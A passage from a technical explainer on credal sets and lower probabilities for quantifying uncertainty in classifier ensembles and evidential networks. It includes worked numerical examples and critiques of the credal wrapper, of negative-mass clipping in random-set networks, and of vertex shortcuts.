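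| fox or wolf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the core, "cat or dog" and "fox or wolf" must each have probability at least 0.5. Their probabilities sum to one, so each is exactly 0.5. The same argument fixes "cat or fox" and "dog or wolf" at 0.5. Dog and fox therefore have equal probabilities, and so do cat and wolf. Every vector in the core then has the form (t, 0.5 − t, 0.5 − t, t) with t between 0 and 0.5. These vectors are the weighted averages of the two members, so the core is the segment between them.

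The intervals are much weaker. Each class ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the interval set contains every probability vector with no entry above 0.5. It includes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which gives probability 1 to the animal being a pet, and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which gives it probability 0. The probability simplex for four classes is a tetrahedron, and the interval set is that tetrahedron without the four corner regions where one class exceeds 0.5. Each region has an eighth of the tetrahedron's volume, so the interval set fills half of it, while the core has zero volume.

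The two worked examples lose information at different steps. With three members and three classes, the step from the hull to the core loses information and the step from the core to intervals loses none. With the four animals, the core is exact, but the intervals lose nearly everything the members had in common.

Besides simplicity, intervals have the technical advantage of always giving a 2-monotone lower probability, as Destercke and colleagues report from earlier work by Luis de Campos and others. In a 2-monotone lower probability, the lower bounds on "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at least as much as the lower bounds on A and B. An envelope on three classes always has this property too, as *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) notes for the minimum of two distributions. The envelope on the four animals does not, because the bounds on "cat or dog" and "cat or fox"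 add up to 1, while those on "cat, dog or fox" and "cat" add up to only 0.5. The property matters because the usual formulas for the corners of a core rely on it.

### What the bounds cost

The number of events doubles with each additional class. For N classes, the envelope requires 2ᴺ − 2 numbers, one for each event except the empty event and the whole set, while the intervals require 2N. Storing the members themselves takes N numbers per member.

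| Classes | Event bounds | Interval bounds | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 20 | 50 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 200 | 500 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 2,000 | 5,000 |

A computer can easily list every event for ten classes, but listing them all for a hundred is impossible. Computing the bound for a single event takes little work for any number of classes, since it requires only one sum per member and one minimum. The computation becomes infeasible only when a later step needs all the events at once, such as converting the bounds into masses, which are weights on sets of classes.

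Manchingal and colleagues avoid the full list by using a clustering technique to pick a fixed number of relevant events and computing bounds only for those. Their random-set network, a classifier that predicts beliefs for sets of classes directly, uses 30 sets for ten classes and 300 for a hundred. Omitting an event removes a condition, so the resulting set of distributions can grow but not shrink. The choice of events also matters, because keeping the single classes without their complements drops the upper bounds on those classes. In the three-member example, keeping only the lower bounds 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a triangle that is larger than the pentagon and has 2.25 times the area of the members' triangle.

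Papers sometimes confuse the computation needed for the convex hull with that needed for the core. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) rejects what it calls the convex hull method as too computationally demanding for problems with many classes. But the steps it lists construct the core, by computing a lower probability for every event, converting these to masses, and finding a corner for every ordering of the classes. The hull requires none of these steps, because its corners are the members that are not averages of the others.

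Some calculations on the hull are easy even with a thousand classes. The lower expectation of any gamble is the smallest of the members' expectations. The lowest entropy in the hull is also the lowest entropy of any member, because averaging distributions never gives an entropy below the lowest of theirs. The stronger argument for a lower probability is therefore that it provides a common form, since some credal classifiers output intervals or beliefs directly and have no members from which to form a hull.

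Researchers use both the hull and the intervals. The *probly* software by Hofman and colleagues builds both credal sets from the same ten trained networks, with an option to drop the members furthest from the average when building the hull. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), which trains ensemble members to different levels of fit to the data, describes both as principled and then uses the intervals. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) also uses intervals, because they are tractable and preserve the lowest and highest probability of every class. The example of the four animals shows how much information intervals can lose even when those extremes are exact.

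### The credal wrapper

The credal wrapper of Wang and colleagues is the best-known method that keeps only the intervals. It applies to a trained ensemble or Bayesian network without changing it. In their motivating example, one weather forecaster favours sun, a second cloud and a third rain. They give rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, so the wrapper keeps only the interval from 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, and does the same for sun and cloud.

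The procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, find the lowest and highest probability that any member gives it.
2. Take the set of all probability vectors within these intervals. It always contains the members, so it is never empty.
3. Find the highest and lowest Shannon entropy of any vector in the set. The highest measures total uncertainty, the lowest measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between them measures epistemic uncertainty.
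4. Choose a single vector from the set, the intersection probability, and predict its most probable class.

In the three-member example, the highest-entropy vector is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), at 1.57 bits, and the lowest-entropy vector is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), at 1.16 bits. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.41 bits. The mutual information of the same members is only 0.07 bits, because it measures their average departure from the mean prediction, whereas the wrapper compares the two extremes.

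The vectors with the highest and lowest entropy here are both members, so the hull would give the same 0.41 bits. For the four animals, the highest entropy is 2 bits and the lowest is 1 bit on both the hull and the interval set. The wrapper's uncertainty score can therefore equal the hull's even when the interval set is much larger than the hull. It is never lower, because the interval set contains the hull.

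Wang and colleagues compute both entropies with a general-purpose optimiser. On one processor, this took about 6 milliseconds per image with 10 classes and 87 milliseconds with 100, compared with a few thousandths of a millisecond for the ordinary calculation. Running the five networks took about 940 milliseconds on the same processor, so the added time is modest by comparison.

Jeevankumar and colleagues find the highest entropy without an optimiser, using a simpler method that resembles pouring water into columns. Each class has a column with a floor at its lower bound and a ceiling at its upper bound. The water rises to a common level, within these bounds, until the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the level stops at 0.3, which gives b and c a probability of 0.3 each, with c just reaching its upper bound, while a stays at its lower bound of 0.4.

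The lowest entropy is harder to find because it always occurs at a corner of the set, and an optimiser that improves a starting point step by step can stop at the wrong corner.

For problems with many classes, Wang and colleagues also shorten the calculation by keeping the classes with the highest intersection probabilities and merging the rest into one. In a separate measurement, reducing 100 classes to 20 cut the time from about 109 to 11 milliseconds, though merging too many classes makes the uncertainty estimates too low.

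Their printed algorithm appears to give the wrong bounds for the merged class. If b and c merge in the three-member example and a stays separate, the merged class should range from 0.3 to 0.6, as the table of event bounds shows. The printed formula gives 0.4 to 0.7, the interval for a, because it computes the bounds on the classes that were kept instead of the merged ones. The mistake may be only in the text and not in the code used for the experiments.

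### Choosing one vector: the intersection probability

A classifier that must name one class needs a way to get from the intervals to a single vector. Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, starts from the idea that nothing in the intervals justifies treating one class differently from another. Each class should therefore receive its lower bound plus the same fraction α of the width of its interval:

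p(k) = l(k) + α · (u(k) − l(k)).

The probabilities must sum to one, and this leaves only one possible value of α:

α = (1 − sum of the lower bounds) / (sum of the widths).

In the three-member example, the lower bounds 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 sum to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The widths 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 also sum to 0.7, so α = 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. The intersection probability is (0.529, 0.286, 0.186), close to the members' average of (0.533, 0.300, 0.167).

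Taking the midpoints of the intervals is simpler, but they may not sum to one. In this example they are 0.55, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.05. Rescaling the lower or upper bounds to sum to one can give a class a probability outside its interval. Cuzzolin's example has three classes, with x between 0.2 and 0.8, y between 0.4 and 1, and z exactly 0.3. Rescaling the lower bounds gives z a probability of 0.33, and rescaling the upper bounds gives it 0.14. The intersection probability is (0.25, 0.45, 0.3), which keeps z at 0.3.

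Cuzzolin's example also contains bounds that no distribution can reach. If z is 0.3 and x is at least 0.2, then y cannot exceed 0.5. Such bounds can distort the result. Suppose y ranges from 0.4 to 0.5 while x keeps its stated range of 0.2 to 0.8. The formula then gives x a probability of 0.286, but lowering the upper bound on x to 0.3, the highest value x can take, gives 0.25. Intervals from an ensemble avoid this problem because at least one member attains each bound.

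Another candidate is the vector with the highest entropy. Cuzzolin objects that finding it requires a complex optimisation, but the water-pouring method of Jeevankumar and colleagues largely removes that difficulty. A better reason to avoid this vector is that it makes the classes as equal as the intervals allow. In the three-member example it is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the prediction of the least confident network.

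The strongest alternative to the intersection probability is the ordinary average of the members, which always lies within the intervals. Wang and colleagues object that the average doesn't use the bounds. But the bounds are a summary of the members that omits how many made each prediction. Suppose four networks predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for classes a, b and c, and a fifth predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The average is (0.58, 0.32, 0.1), which favours a. The intervals are 0.1 to 0.7 for a, 0.2 to 0.8 for b and exactly 0.1 for c. The intersection probability is then (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which favours b even though four of the five networks favour a.

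This happens because the intervals reduce the five networks to two distinct predictions, and the intersection probability of two distinct predictions is always their midpoint. Someone who regards every member as equally admissible may accept the result, since four similar networks may share a mistake. For an ensemble of identically trained networks, though, the four that agree are usually better evidence than the one that differs. Such reversals seem to be rare. With five networks on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.57% for the average and 93.47% for the intersection probability on one architecture, and 93.36% and 93.35% on another.

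## Mass functions, negative masses and the vertices of the credal set

A coherent lower probability describes its credal set through lower bounds on the probabilities of events. Scoring a prediction also requires knowing the set's size and its vertices, or corners. Manchingal and colleagues find both by converting the bounds into masses, which are weights on sets of classes. Some ensembles produce negative masses, and replacing these with zero can produce a credal set that contains none of the members' predictions.

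### Weights on sets of classes

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, explain masses with a fair die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. The observer sees a 3, 4, 5 or 6 with probability 1/6 each, and a covered face with probability 1/3. When a covered face comes up, the observer knows only that the result is 1 or 2. The observer can therefore put a mass of 1/6 on each visible face and 1/3 on the set "1 or 2", without deciding how to divide that third between the two numbers.

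A mass function m works in the same way for classes. It gives every set of classes a weight of zero or more, with no weight on the empty set, and the weights sum to one. The corresponding belief function gives each event the total mass of the sets inside it:

L(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A.

For the die, the belief in "1" is 0, the belief in "1 or 2" is 1/3, and the belief in "1, 2 or 3" is 1/2. The upper probability of an event is the total mass of the sets that overlap it, which is 1/3 for "1". An ordinary probability distribution is the special case with all the mass on single classes. If all the mass is on the full set of classes, the belief function is vacuous.

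Every belief function is a coherent lower probability. Its core consists of exactly the distributions obtained by dividing the mass of each set, in any proportions, among the classes in that set.

The masses also determine a single prediction, the pignistic probability, which splits the mass of each set equally among its classes. Philippe Smets proposed it for making decisions with belief functions. It gives faces 1 and 2 of the die probability 1/6 each.

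### Recovering the masses from the bounds

An ensemble supplies bounds, so the conversion has to run from L to m. The formula for this is the Möbius inverse. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, gives it as

m(A) = sum over all subsets B of A of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) · L(B),

where |A| is the number of classes in A. The sign is positive for A itself, negative for subsets with one class fewer, positive for those with two fewer, and so on. The alternating signs cancel the double counting that occurs when smaller sets overlap.

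The three members of the ensemble in the previous section predicted (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for a, b and c. The mass of a single class is its lower bound. For "a or b" the formula gives 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.1. For the full set it gives 1 − (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3) + (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.1.

| Set | Lower probability | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 |
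| a or b | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| a or c | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| b or c | 0.3 | 0 |
| a, b or c | 1 | 0.1 |

The upper probability of class a is 0.7, the sum of its own mass of 0.4 and the 0.1 on each of the three larger sets with mass. Assigning the mass of "a or b" and of the full set to b, and the mass of "a or c" to c, gives the vertex (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which no member predicted. The pignistic probability is (0.533, 0.283, 0.183), close to the members' average of (0.533, 0.300, 0.167).

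The masses also give a measure of the size of the set. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's non-specificity is the average logarithm of set size:

NS = sum of m(A) · ln|A| over all non-empty sets A.

Single classes contribute nothing because ln 1 = 0. The example gives 0.2 · ln 2 + 0.1 · ln 3 ≈ 0.248 nats. A single distribution has a non-specificity of zero, and the largest value with three classes is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, for the vacuous lower probability. Manchingal and colleagues use non-specificity as a penalty when they score models.

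### What a negative mass means

The example above has no negative masses, but coherence does not guarantee this. Three increasingly strict conditions apply to lower probabilities. The weakest is coherence. Next comes 2-monotonicity, the condition from the previous section that L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) for every pair of events. Every 2-monotone lower probability is coherent. A belief function satisfies a similar inequality for every number of events. With three events it is

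L(A or B or C) ≥ L(A) + L(B) + L(C) − L(A and B) − L(A and C) − L(B and C) + L(A and B and C).

Cuzzolin defines belief functions through these inequalities and notes that the definition through masses is equivalent. A lower probability is therefore a belief function exactly when its Möbius inverse has no negative values.

Suppose three networks predict (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Each single class has lower probability 0 and each pair has 0.5. These bounds are 2-monotone but not 3-monotone, because the inequality for the three pairs would require 1 ≥ 1.5. The Möbius inverse gives each pair a mass of 0.5 and the full set a mass of −0.5.

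These bounds are valid. Their core is the triangle with the three predictions as its corners, so they describe the ensemble without loss. The three pairs together contribute 1.5 to the lower probability of the full set, and the negative mass of −0.5 brings the total back to 1. A negative mass cannot be a share of probability still to be divided among classes, so the interpretation used for the covered die does not apply here. Intervals of 0 to 0.5 on each class give the same bounds, so probability intervals need not give belief functions either.

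The envelope for the four animals from the previous section is not even 2-monotone. "Cat or dog", "cat or fox", "dog or wolf" and "fox or wolf" each have mass 0.5, each set of three animals has −0.5, and the full set has 1. An ensemble of two members on three classes always gives a belief function, with no negative masses, because the mass of the full set is exactly zero.

### Replacing negative masses with zero

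The minimum over a set of members is already a coherent lower probability, by the lower envelope theorem, even if some of its masses are negative. Manchingal and colleagues nevertheless write that "to ensure a coherent lower probability, we set all negative masses to zero." Clipping the masses in this way can at most turn a coherent lower probability into a belief function, and that changes the credal set.

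Removing the negative masses also makes the total exceed one, because the masses from the Möbius inverse sum to one with the negative ones included. The paper does not mention rescaling. Suppose three members predict (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4), (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for classes a, b, c and d. They disagree about a, b and c but all give d a probability of 0.4.

| Set | Lower probability | Mass | After clipping | After rescaling |
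|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.308 |
| a or b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.231 |
| a or c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.231 |
| b or c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.231 |
| a, b or c | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, with all other sets at zero | | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

Clipping without rescaling gives lower bounds of 0.4 on d and 0.9 on "a, b or c". Exactly one of these two events must occur, but their bounds sum to 1.3, so the new bounds incur a sure loss even though the original ones were coherent.

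Rescaling restores a valid belief function, but for a different prediction. The only set with mass that contains class d is {d}, so the lower and upper probabilities of d are both 0.4/1.3 ≈ 0.308. Every member gave d a probability of 0.4, so the new credal set excludes all three members and every average of them. It therefore has no point in common with the envelope's core, which was the triangle with the three predictions as corners. Non-specificity has also risen from 0.294 to 0.480 nats, although the members have not changed.

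The same happens whenever all members give a class the same positive probability and the envelope has a negative mass somewhere. That class's whole probability is its own mass, and rescaling shrinks it. Exact agreement is rare among trained networks, but the masses vary continuously with the predictions, so members that nearly agree on d also fall outside the set. In other cases the correction only makes the set larger. For the three networks that split their probability equally between two classes, clipping and rescaling give each pair a mass of 1/3. The upper probability of each class rises from 0.5 to 0.667, and the new set contains all three predictions.

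In the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal describes a later version of the step, which adds the full set of classes with whatever mass is needed to bring the total to one. This works when the other masses total less than one, which can happen if the calculation omits some events or leaves the full set's mass until the end. After clipping a complete Möbius inverse, however, the masses always total at least one. In the example, the step would add a new negative mass of −0.3.

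Measuring non-specificity doesn't require clipping either. In 2000 Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral extended the measure to general credal sets by applying the same formula to the Möbius inverse of the lower envelope, including any negative masses. The value of 0.294 above comes from that calculation.

### How a similar correction behaves in a trained classifier

The size of this effect in real ensembles is unknown, but Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, measured a closely related correction in language models. They adapted two models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, to answer four-option medical examination questions. Each model's last layer estimates a lower probability for each of the 14 sets of answers other than the empty and full sets. The method then converts these estimates into masses, first for single answers, then for pairs and triples. It replaces negative masses with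 zero, gives any shortfall to the full set, and rescales the result to sum to one.

Across six versions of the classifier, the masses summed to more than one on 95.84% to 99.92% of the 1,273 test questions, so the shortfall rule rarely applied. Every prediction contained at least one negative value. On average, the correction changed the masses by a total of 1.23 to 2.81, which is large given that valid masses sum to 1.

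These figures do not transfer directly to ensembles. The network outputs the 14 estimates separately, so they need not be coherent, whereas an ensemble's envelope always is. The conversion also differs from the Möbius inverse because it subtracts only the non-negative masses of smaller sets. The result shows that a working system can routinely need rescaling, but an ensemble may need it much less often.

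Achara and colleagues also derived how rescaling changes the width of an answer's probability interval, which they use as its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the set "B or C" and the single answer A each have a mass of 0.6 before rescaling. The total is 1.2, so the width for C is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the mass on A rises to 0.9, the total becomes 1.5 and the width for C falls to 0.4. The model appears more certain about C although only its estimate for A has changed. Rescaling also affected class d in the ensemble example, although the members disagreed only about other classes.

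### Outer and inner approximations

If a later calculation needs a belief function, an outer or inner approximation is safer than clipping and rescaling. An outer approximation lowers some of the lower bounds until they have the required form, so its core contains the original core and keeps every member. An inner approximation raises lower bounds, so its core lies inside the original one. Clipping and rescaling produces neither kind of approximation, because in the example it lowered both the lower and the upper bound on d.

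Enrique Miranda, Ignacio Montes and Paolo Vicig study outer approximations in *On the selection of an optimal outer approximation of a coherent lower probability* (2021), and Miranda, Montes and Presa study inner approximations in *Inner approximations of coherent lower probabilities and their application to decision making problems* (2023). Manchingal and colleagues cite both papers only as background on coherence, not for the treatment of negative masses.

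The ensemble that agrees on d shows why selection is a problem. Each row of the table below describes one possible credal set.

| Version | Masses | Range for a | Value of d | Members inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | d 0.4; ab, ac and bc 0.3 each; abc −0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Clipped and rescaled | d 0.308; ab, ac and bc 0.231 each | 0 to 0.462 | 0.308 | 0 |
| Outer, even | d 0.4; ab, ac and bc 0.2 each | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 |
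| Outer, uneven | d 0.4; ab and ac 0.3 each | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Inner | d 0.4; a 0.3; bc 0.3 | exactly 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 |

Both outer approximations leave d at 0.4 and keep all three members. The even one reduces the bound on each pair from 0.3 to 0.2. The uneven one keeps the bounds on "a or b" and "a or c" at 0.3 and reduces the bound on "b or c" to 0. Neither can be tightened without exceeding an original bound or ceasing to be a belief function. Both have a non-specificity of 0.416 nats, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. The even version seems the better choice for a classifier because the members' predictions give no reason to treat a differently from b and c.

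The inner approximation assigns a belief of 0.3 to a class that one network gave zero probability, so it excludes that network's prediction from the set. This is hard to justify when all ensemble members count as admissible, so an outer approximation is the natural default. Its masses must be non-negative and sum to one, and the belief in each event must not exceed its original bound. These constraints are linear, so standard linear programming can find an outer approximation. With ten classes the problem has 1,023 unknown masses, which is manageable, but with a hundred classes listing them all would be infeasible.

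### From masses to vertices

The masses also give the corners of the credal set through a formula that uses orderings of the classes. Put the classes in any order x₁, x₂, …, x_N. The first class receives the mass of every set that contains it. The second receives the mass of every set that contains it but not the first, and so on:

p(xᵢ) = sum of m(A) over sets A that contain xᵢ and none of x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁.

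This equals the increase in the upper probability when xᵢ is added to the classes before it. In the first example, the order b, c, a gives b a total of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Class c then receives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and a keeps its own 0.4, which gives the corner (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The six possible orders give the five corners of the pentagon, with (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) appearing twice. The average of all six vectors is the pignistic probability.

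The formula gives exactly the vertices of the core if the lower probability is 2-monotone. Otherwise it can give points outside the core. With the four animals in the order cat, dog, fox, wolf, cat receives its upper probability of 0.5. Adding dog leaves the upper probability at 0.5, so dog receives 0. Adding fox raises it to 1, so fox receives 0.5 and wolf receives 0. The resulting vector, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), gives "dog or wolf" a probability of 0. Both members gave that event 0.5, so its lower bound is 0.5 and the vector is outside the core. Eight of the 24 orders give vectors outside the core.

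Manchingal and colleagues apply the formula after clipping negative masses to zero. If the masses are then rescaled, they define a belief function, which is always 2-monotone, so the formula correctly gives the vertices of a credal set, but clipping has changed that set. Their plots of a Bayesian network's credal sets could not have revealed a problem with the formula itself, because the plots use three classes, and every coherent lower probability on three classes is 2-monotone.

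### The shortcut with two vertices per class

The number of orderings of the classes grows faster than the number of events. There are 24 for four classes, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ for a hundred. Manchingal and colleagues therefore use only two orderings per class, one with the class first and one with it last. A class that comes first receives its upper probability, and one that comes last receives only its own mass, which is its lower probability. This gives 2N vertices for N classes, or 200 for a hundred.

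The chosen vertices may not span the whole set. The paper does not specify how to order the remaining classes. If they stay in alphabetical order in the first example, the six orderings include a, b, c twice and never include c, b, a. The vertex (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is the third member's prediction, is then missing.

The shortcut does not change the score that Manchingal and colleagues compute. The score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class to the nearest vertex. When the true class is certain, this divergence is −ln p(true class), so the nearest vertex is the one that gives the true class the highest probability. With non-negative masses, a class gets its highest probability when it comes first in the ordering, and the shortcut puts every class first once. The shortcut and the complete list of vertices therefore give the same distance for every image. Neither is needed,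 because this highest probability is the sum of the masses of the sets that contain the true class.

This makes the published test of the shortcut puzzling. Manchingal and colleagues compared 8 vertices with all 24 on four classes of CIFAR-10, for a Bayesian network and a deep ensemble.

| Model and vertices | Distance, misclassified images | Non-specificity, correct images | Non-specificity, misclassified images |
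|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 8 | 0.612 | 0.564 | 0.611 |
| Bayesian, 24 | 0.336 | 0.033 | 0.286 |
| Ensemble, 8 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble, 24 | 0.335 | 0.080 | 0.656 |

The ensemble's distance is smaller with 8 vertices than with 24. That is impossible for the same predictions and masses, since the nearest of 24 points cannot be further away than the nearest of 8 of them. Non-specificity also changes, by a factor of 17 for the Bayesian network on correctly classified images, although its formula uses only the masses. Something besides the number of vertices must have differed between the runs, perhaps the sampled predictions or the treatment of the masses. The table also gives the wrong score for the Bayesian network's misclassified images with 24 vertices, 0.365 instead of 0.336 + 0.286 = 0.622.

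Manchingal and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is often better than the full calculation, because it keeps only the most relevant orderings. The test can't support that conclusion. The argument from the first position in the ordering supports only the weaker claim that the shortcut is exact for this distance. Calculations that depend on the whole shape of the set would need more vertices.

### A fixed budget of sets

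There are as many masses as events, so large problems rely on a clustering technique that Manchingal and colleagues take from their random-set network. To find classes that are easy to confuse, it compresses the features that a trained network extracts from the training images to three dimensions, then fits an ellipsoid around 95% of the points of each class. For each set of classes, it divides the volume common to all their ellipsoids by the volume they cover together, and keeps the sets with the highest ratios. For a hundred classes, the network's budget is 200 sets besides the single classes, but there are 4,950 pairs, so most pairs get no bound of their own.

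When none of the masses is negative, leaving out sets only enlarges the credal set. If the budget for the first example contains only the single classes, "a or b" and the full set, the single classes have masses 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, "a or b" has mass 0.1, and the full set receives the remaining 0.2. The upper probability of b rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and non-specificity rises from 0.248 to 0.289. Manchingal's rule of giving the remaining mass to the full set works as intended here.

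A budget does not prevent negative masses, though. In the example with d at 0.4, suppose the budget includes the three pairs but not "a, b or c". Only the full set then has a negative mass, 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. Clipping and rescaling again reduces d to 0.308.

The choice of sets also depends only on the training images, so it is the same for every input, while the ensemble members may disagree about different classes on different inputs. On an unfamiliar photograph, they could split between two classes that never overlap in the training data, and the budget would then probably lack the relevant set.

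Manchingal's thesis has evidence in favour of small budgets, but for training a network rather than translating an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a random-set network with all 1,024 sets reached an accuracy of 92.66%, against 93.53% with 30 sets. The smaller version was also better at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. Manchingal attributes this to the difficulty of learning so many outputs at once. Translating an ensemble involves no learning, so small budgets lose this advantage. Each extra bound makes the description of the members more exact and adds only computing time.

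### Calculating without listing the vertices

For 2-monotone bounds, many questions about the credal set need neither the full list of events nor the full list of vertices. Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026), in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities*, study the highest entropy of any distribution in the core, which is the measure of total uncertainty that the credal wrapper also uses. Abellán and Moral gave a method for it in 2006:

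1. Find the set A with the highest ratio of lower probability to number of classes, L(A)/|A|. If several sets tie, take the largest.
2. Give each class in A that ratio as its probability.
3. Remove these classes, replace the bound on each remaining event B by L(A or B) − L(A), and repeat.

In the first example, class a has the highest ratio, 0.4. After class a is removed, the bounds are 0.3 on b, 0.2 on c and 0.6 on "b or c". The ratio is 0.3 for both b and "b or c", so the tie goes to the larger set and each of its classes receives 0.3. The result is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the same vector that the water-pouring method gave from the intervals.

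Earlier authors considered the method difficult because its first step appears to need every event. Vu and colleagues show that 2-monotonicity allows a much faster search, because 2-monotone functions can be maximised efficiently and the number of searches needed is proportional to the number of classes. The worst-case time is therefore polynomial, but it grows as a high power of the number of classes, so the exact method is slow for large problems.

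For those cases they propose an approximation that moves step by step towards the best vertex of the core. Finding that vertex takes only one ordering, because applying the vertex formula to the classes from highest payoff to lowest maximises a gamble's average payoff. For example, if a gamble on the first example pays 1 for b, 0 for c and −1 for a, the order is b, c, a. The formula then gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average payoff of 0. On a laptop, with artificial bounds on 20,000 classes, the approximation took between 4 and 6 seconds and guaranteed an error below 0.1%.

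The condition still matters, as a gamble on the four animals that pays 3 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for fox and 0 for wolf shows. Sorting the classes and applying the formula gives the invalid vector (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and an average payoff of 2. The average payoff is 1.5 under both members, so it is 1.5 under every distribution in the core. These methods can therefore be inapplicable to an ensemble on four or more classes unless one first replaces its envelope with a 2-monotone outer approximation.

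Probability intervals are one such approximation, and they need no test because they are always 2-monotone. Vu and colleagues give a separate algorithm for them that found the highest entropy for ten million classes in about 0.3 seconds, compared with 13 to 25 seconds for an older method. For belief functions, the search becomes a maximum-flow problem on a network of classes and sets. Its running time depends on how many sets have mass, which a fixed limit on the number of sets keeps small.

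## Three ways to turn an evidential prediction into a lower probability

An evidential network outputs a single Dirichlet distribution, so there are no separate members' predictions to take a minimum over. There are at least three other ways to get a lower probability, and they can give very different bounds. In the example below, sampling from the Dirichlet distribution gives the leading class a lower probability of about 0.22, while reading the network's output as a belief function gives 0.5. Combining several evidential networks gives a lower probability that depends on what the other networks predict.

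### From evidence to a Dirichlet distribution

An ordinary classifier uses the softmax formula to turn the network's final scores into probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with a function that keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. The results are the evidence for each class, and adding one to each gives the Dirichlet parameters. If the evidence for classes a, b and c is (4, 1, 0), the parameters are (5, 2, 1), the Dirichlet strength S is 8, and the average prediction is (0.625, 0.25, 0.125).

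The rule comes from Bayesian statistics for counts. Updating the uniform Dirichlet distribution (1, 1, 1) after observing class a four times and class b once gives (5, 2, 1). A network's evidence takes the place of these counts but isn't itself a count, and its size depends on the loss function used in training.

That loss has three parts. In the example, for an image whose true class is a, the squared distance between the average prediction and (1, 0, 0) contributes 0.219, and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution contributes 0.059. The third part penalizes evidence for wrong classes. It measures how far the Dirichlet distribution is from uniform after the evidence for the true class is removed, which leaves parameters (1, 2, 1). At full weight, this penalty adds 0.265.

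Sensoy and colleagues use handwritten digits to explain why the penalty is needed. A large circle is good evidence for a 0, but some 6s contain one too. If the training set has few such 6s, reducing the evidence that a circle gives for 0 may raise the total loss, in which case the network keeps producing misleading evidence for 0 when it sees one of them. They also tried two loss functions based on the logarithm of the probability, but these produced excessively high belief in some classes and less stable results.

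### Sampling from the Dirichlet distribution

Manchingal and colleagues take the lower envelope of 100 Dirichlet draws. In the example, class a has a probability below 0.22 in about 0.7% of draws, so the smallest of 100 values is about equally likely to fall above or below 0.22. The largest is typically about 0.94.

This method treats all three model types alike, but it adds randomness to the network's exact prediction. In nine runs out of ten, the lower bound on a is between about 0.12 and 0.30. The set also grows with the number of draws and approaches the whole triangle, because a Dirichlet distribution gives every region of the triangle some probability.

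In their experiments, the evidential network's sets were almost vacuous. The average non-specificity was 2.267 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum for ten classes is ln 10 ≈ 2.303. On MNIST it was 2.260, although the network classified 94.42% of the images correctly. If the masses sum to one, single classes together held less than 2% of the mass on average on both datasets.

Sampling alone probably doesn't explain this. Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes in which one class has evidence of 40 and the rest have none. The lowest probability for that class among 100 draws would typically be about 0.67, which limits non-specificity to about 0.76. Non-specificity near its maximum therefore suggests that the network in the experiments produced very little evidence.

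### Reading the output as a belief function

Sensoy and colleagues took their design from subjective logic, which extends probability with an explicit amount of uncertainty. For K classes with evidence eₖ, it defines

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S.

Here bₖ is the belief in class k and u is the uncertainty, and the beliefs and u sum to one. In the example, the beliefs are 0.5 for a, 0.125 for b and 0 for c, and the uncertainty is 0.375. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024), u can be interpreted as belief mass on the entire set of classes. The output is then already a mass function, so it needs no sampling or Möbius inverse and has no negative masses to repair.

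A class's upper probability is its own mass plus the 0.375 on the whole set, so the probability of class a lies between 0.5 and 0.875, that of b between 0.125 and 0.5, and that of c between 0 and 0.375. Non-specificity is u · ln K, or 0.412 nats here.

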